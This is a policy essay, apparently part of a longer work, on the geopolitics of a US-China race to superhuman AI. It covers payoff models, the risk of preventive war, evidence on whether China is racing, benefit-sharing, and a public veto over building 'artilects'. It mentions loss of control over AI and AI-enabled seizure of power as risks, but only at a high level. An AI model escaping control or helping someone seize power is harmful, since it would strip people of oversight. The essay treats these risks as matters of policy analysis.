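Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superhuman AI also make the race extremely dangerous. If superhuman AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have good reason to attack before the leader finishes building it. The leader might avoid an attack in three ways, none of them satisfactory. Its rivals might not understand the danger, but then they wouldn't be racing. It might keep the project secret, but the project's size would make that very hard. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spend time on safety without risking defeat. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner advocates is therefore the most likely to provoke an attack.

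They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly started fighting. This is weak evidence, because nobody dies in a war game and players may take risks that real leaders wouldn't.

The risk of losing control of AI would rise too. An advantage could become decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, which would leave engineers little time to learn how to control it. Rendall and colleagues add that whoever cares least about safety may win, since careful work takes longer.

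Winning the race could also destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. An AI that could overpower China could also overpower the rest of America, so whoever controlled it might be able to seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race increases this risk, because officials would develop the AI quickly and secretly, without public debate.

These dangers can reverse the decision in Katzke and Futerman's example. Suppose racing also brings a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic war and a 5 percent chance of a coup by whoever controls the AI. If the risks are independent, racing's total risk of disaster is about 23 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95), which is worse than the 20 percent risk from holding back. But if holding back raised the chance of a Chinese victory to 30 percent, racing would be better again.

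Katzke and Futerman claim that a country should race only if it expects its rival to, and they assign payoffs to each outcome. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the same calculation as for the two AI companies earlier, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. So inspections could be useful even if they are far from perfect.

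But this threshold is low because mutual restraint was assigned a value of 10. If it were worth only 3, as it was for the companies, each country would need to be more than 50 percent confident in the other. *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, assumes that racing is to each country's advantage and concludes that countries will keep speeding up until they share an understanding of the risks and have a way to coordinate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation can become possible once a model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. We can't determine the size of those dangers from the mathematics.

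People who favour racing and people who oppose it mainly disagree about these points:

- **How suddenly AI will improve.** Mazarr expects many small and uneven steps. If he is right, neither racing nor attacking is urgent, because no single step would give one country control.
- **Whether a country that is behind would attack.** Katzke and Futerman think it well might, while Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war unlikely.
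- **Whether the leader would use its lead for safety.** Aschenbrenner assumes that it would. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superhuman AI would do what people want.
- **Whether rivals would carry on if the leader slowed down.** For the United States, this mostly depends on China.

### Is China racing to superhuman AI?

China wants to lead the world in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing to build superhuman AI. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the government wasn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were in such a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the idea of China racing was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American AI companies benefit from this idea because they can use it to argue against regulation.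 Mazarr wrote in February that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

China's official plans are consistent with this. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy, with a target of 70 percent adoption for AI agents and devices by 2027. But some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim.

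Public statements wouldn't reveal a secret government project. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it might appear not to be racing when it can't go faster. If Washington slowed down, Beijing might see a chance to win and change its plans.

This evidence suggests that China is trying to stay close behind and profit from AI, but isn't putting everything into being first to superhuman AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it became convinced that America was. The United States should therefore watch for signs that China is racing, such as Beijing taking over China's leading AI companies or moving large numbers of chips to military sites, and should not announce a race before seeing such signs.

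### Sharing the benefits

A country has less to fear from falling behind if it will still get the medicines and other benefits of AI. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise uses of AI that would help everyone, such as eliminating diseases. Mueller also mentions agreements to share technology, which could make peace more attractive than an attack.

The leading country might promise to share the benefits of AI and then keep them for itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the international programme COVAX aimed to supply two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but rich countries bought up much of the early supply and COVAX delivered fewer than half of the doses in time. A country that wants others to believe it will share should start now, with goods that the recipients can keep using if relations get worse. The United States, for example, could give poorer countries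 AI systems that run on computers in their own hospitals, so that it couldn't switch them off remotely.

But sharing technology can also strengthen a rival. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Similarly, the knowledge behind an AI-designed medicine might help someone design a biological weapon, so sharing the medicine would be safer than sharing the system that designed it.

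Research on keeping AI under control is worth sharing, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superhuman machine. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such research would also signal that America wanted to cooperate. But some of it would also make AI more useful, so governments would have to decide case by case what to publish.

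Benefit-sharing may stop a country from racing out of fear of becoming poor, but it can't replace limits on the use of force.

### Guarantees to people at home

Opponents of AI within a country may also fear being overpowered by the machines or by the people who control them. Some measures meant to reassure China would protect Americans too. An AI that refused illegal orders would be less useful to a president planning a coup, and stronger congressional oversight would make it harder to prepare one in secret.

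Governments could also protect people who want to live without AI. The United States already makes exceptions for the Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade. European data protection law gives everyone a limited right not to have a machine alone make important decisions about them. A broader law could guarantee access to human teachers, doctors and officials, and let towns keep AI out of their public services.

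This might satisfy people who dislike what AI does to their work or community. It would not reassure a Terran who expects artilects to kill everyone, because a town without AI would be no safer than anywhere else.

A public veto over the final step would address their fear more directly. Austria has done something similar. By 1978 it had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and the government held a referendum on whether to switch it on. About 50.5 percent voted no, so the plant never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Supporters accepted the narrow defeat even though the country had already paid for the plant.

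A vote on superhuman AI would be harder to organise than the Zwentendorf vote, which was about a step everyone understood, switching on a nuclear plant. Nobody knows which training run would produce an artilect, and the run itself might be dangerous, so the law would have to require a vote well before that point, perhaps before developers could let AI take over most of the work of building its successors. Voters would also need to hear from experts who don't work for the AI companies.

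The veto has to bind the builders while courts and police are still strong enough to enforce it. If a company could already use its AI to overpower the state, it could ignore the veto. A national vote would also leave foreigners exposed to the risk without a say, and it wouldn't stop another country from building an artilect.

Builders need guarantees too, or they may see a veto as a permanent ban. The law could require another vote after a fixed number of years, or sooner if an independent panel found strong new evidence of safety. It could also protect builders' right to campaign for a different result and their freedom to keep working on less powerful AI. Committed Cosmists might still refuse to wait, and many Terrans would object to repeated votes on something that could not be undone if it went wrong. But both sides could still win lawfully, so neither would have to attack first to avoid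 permanent defeat.
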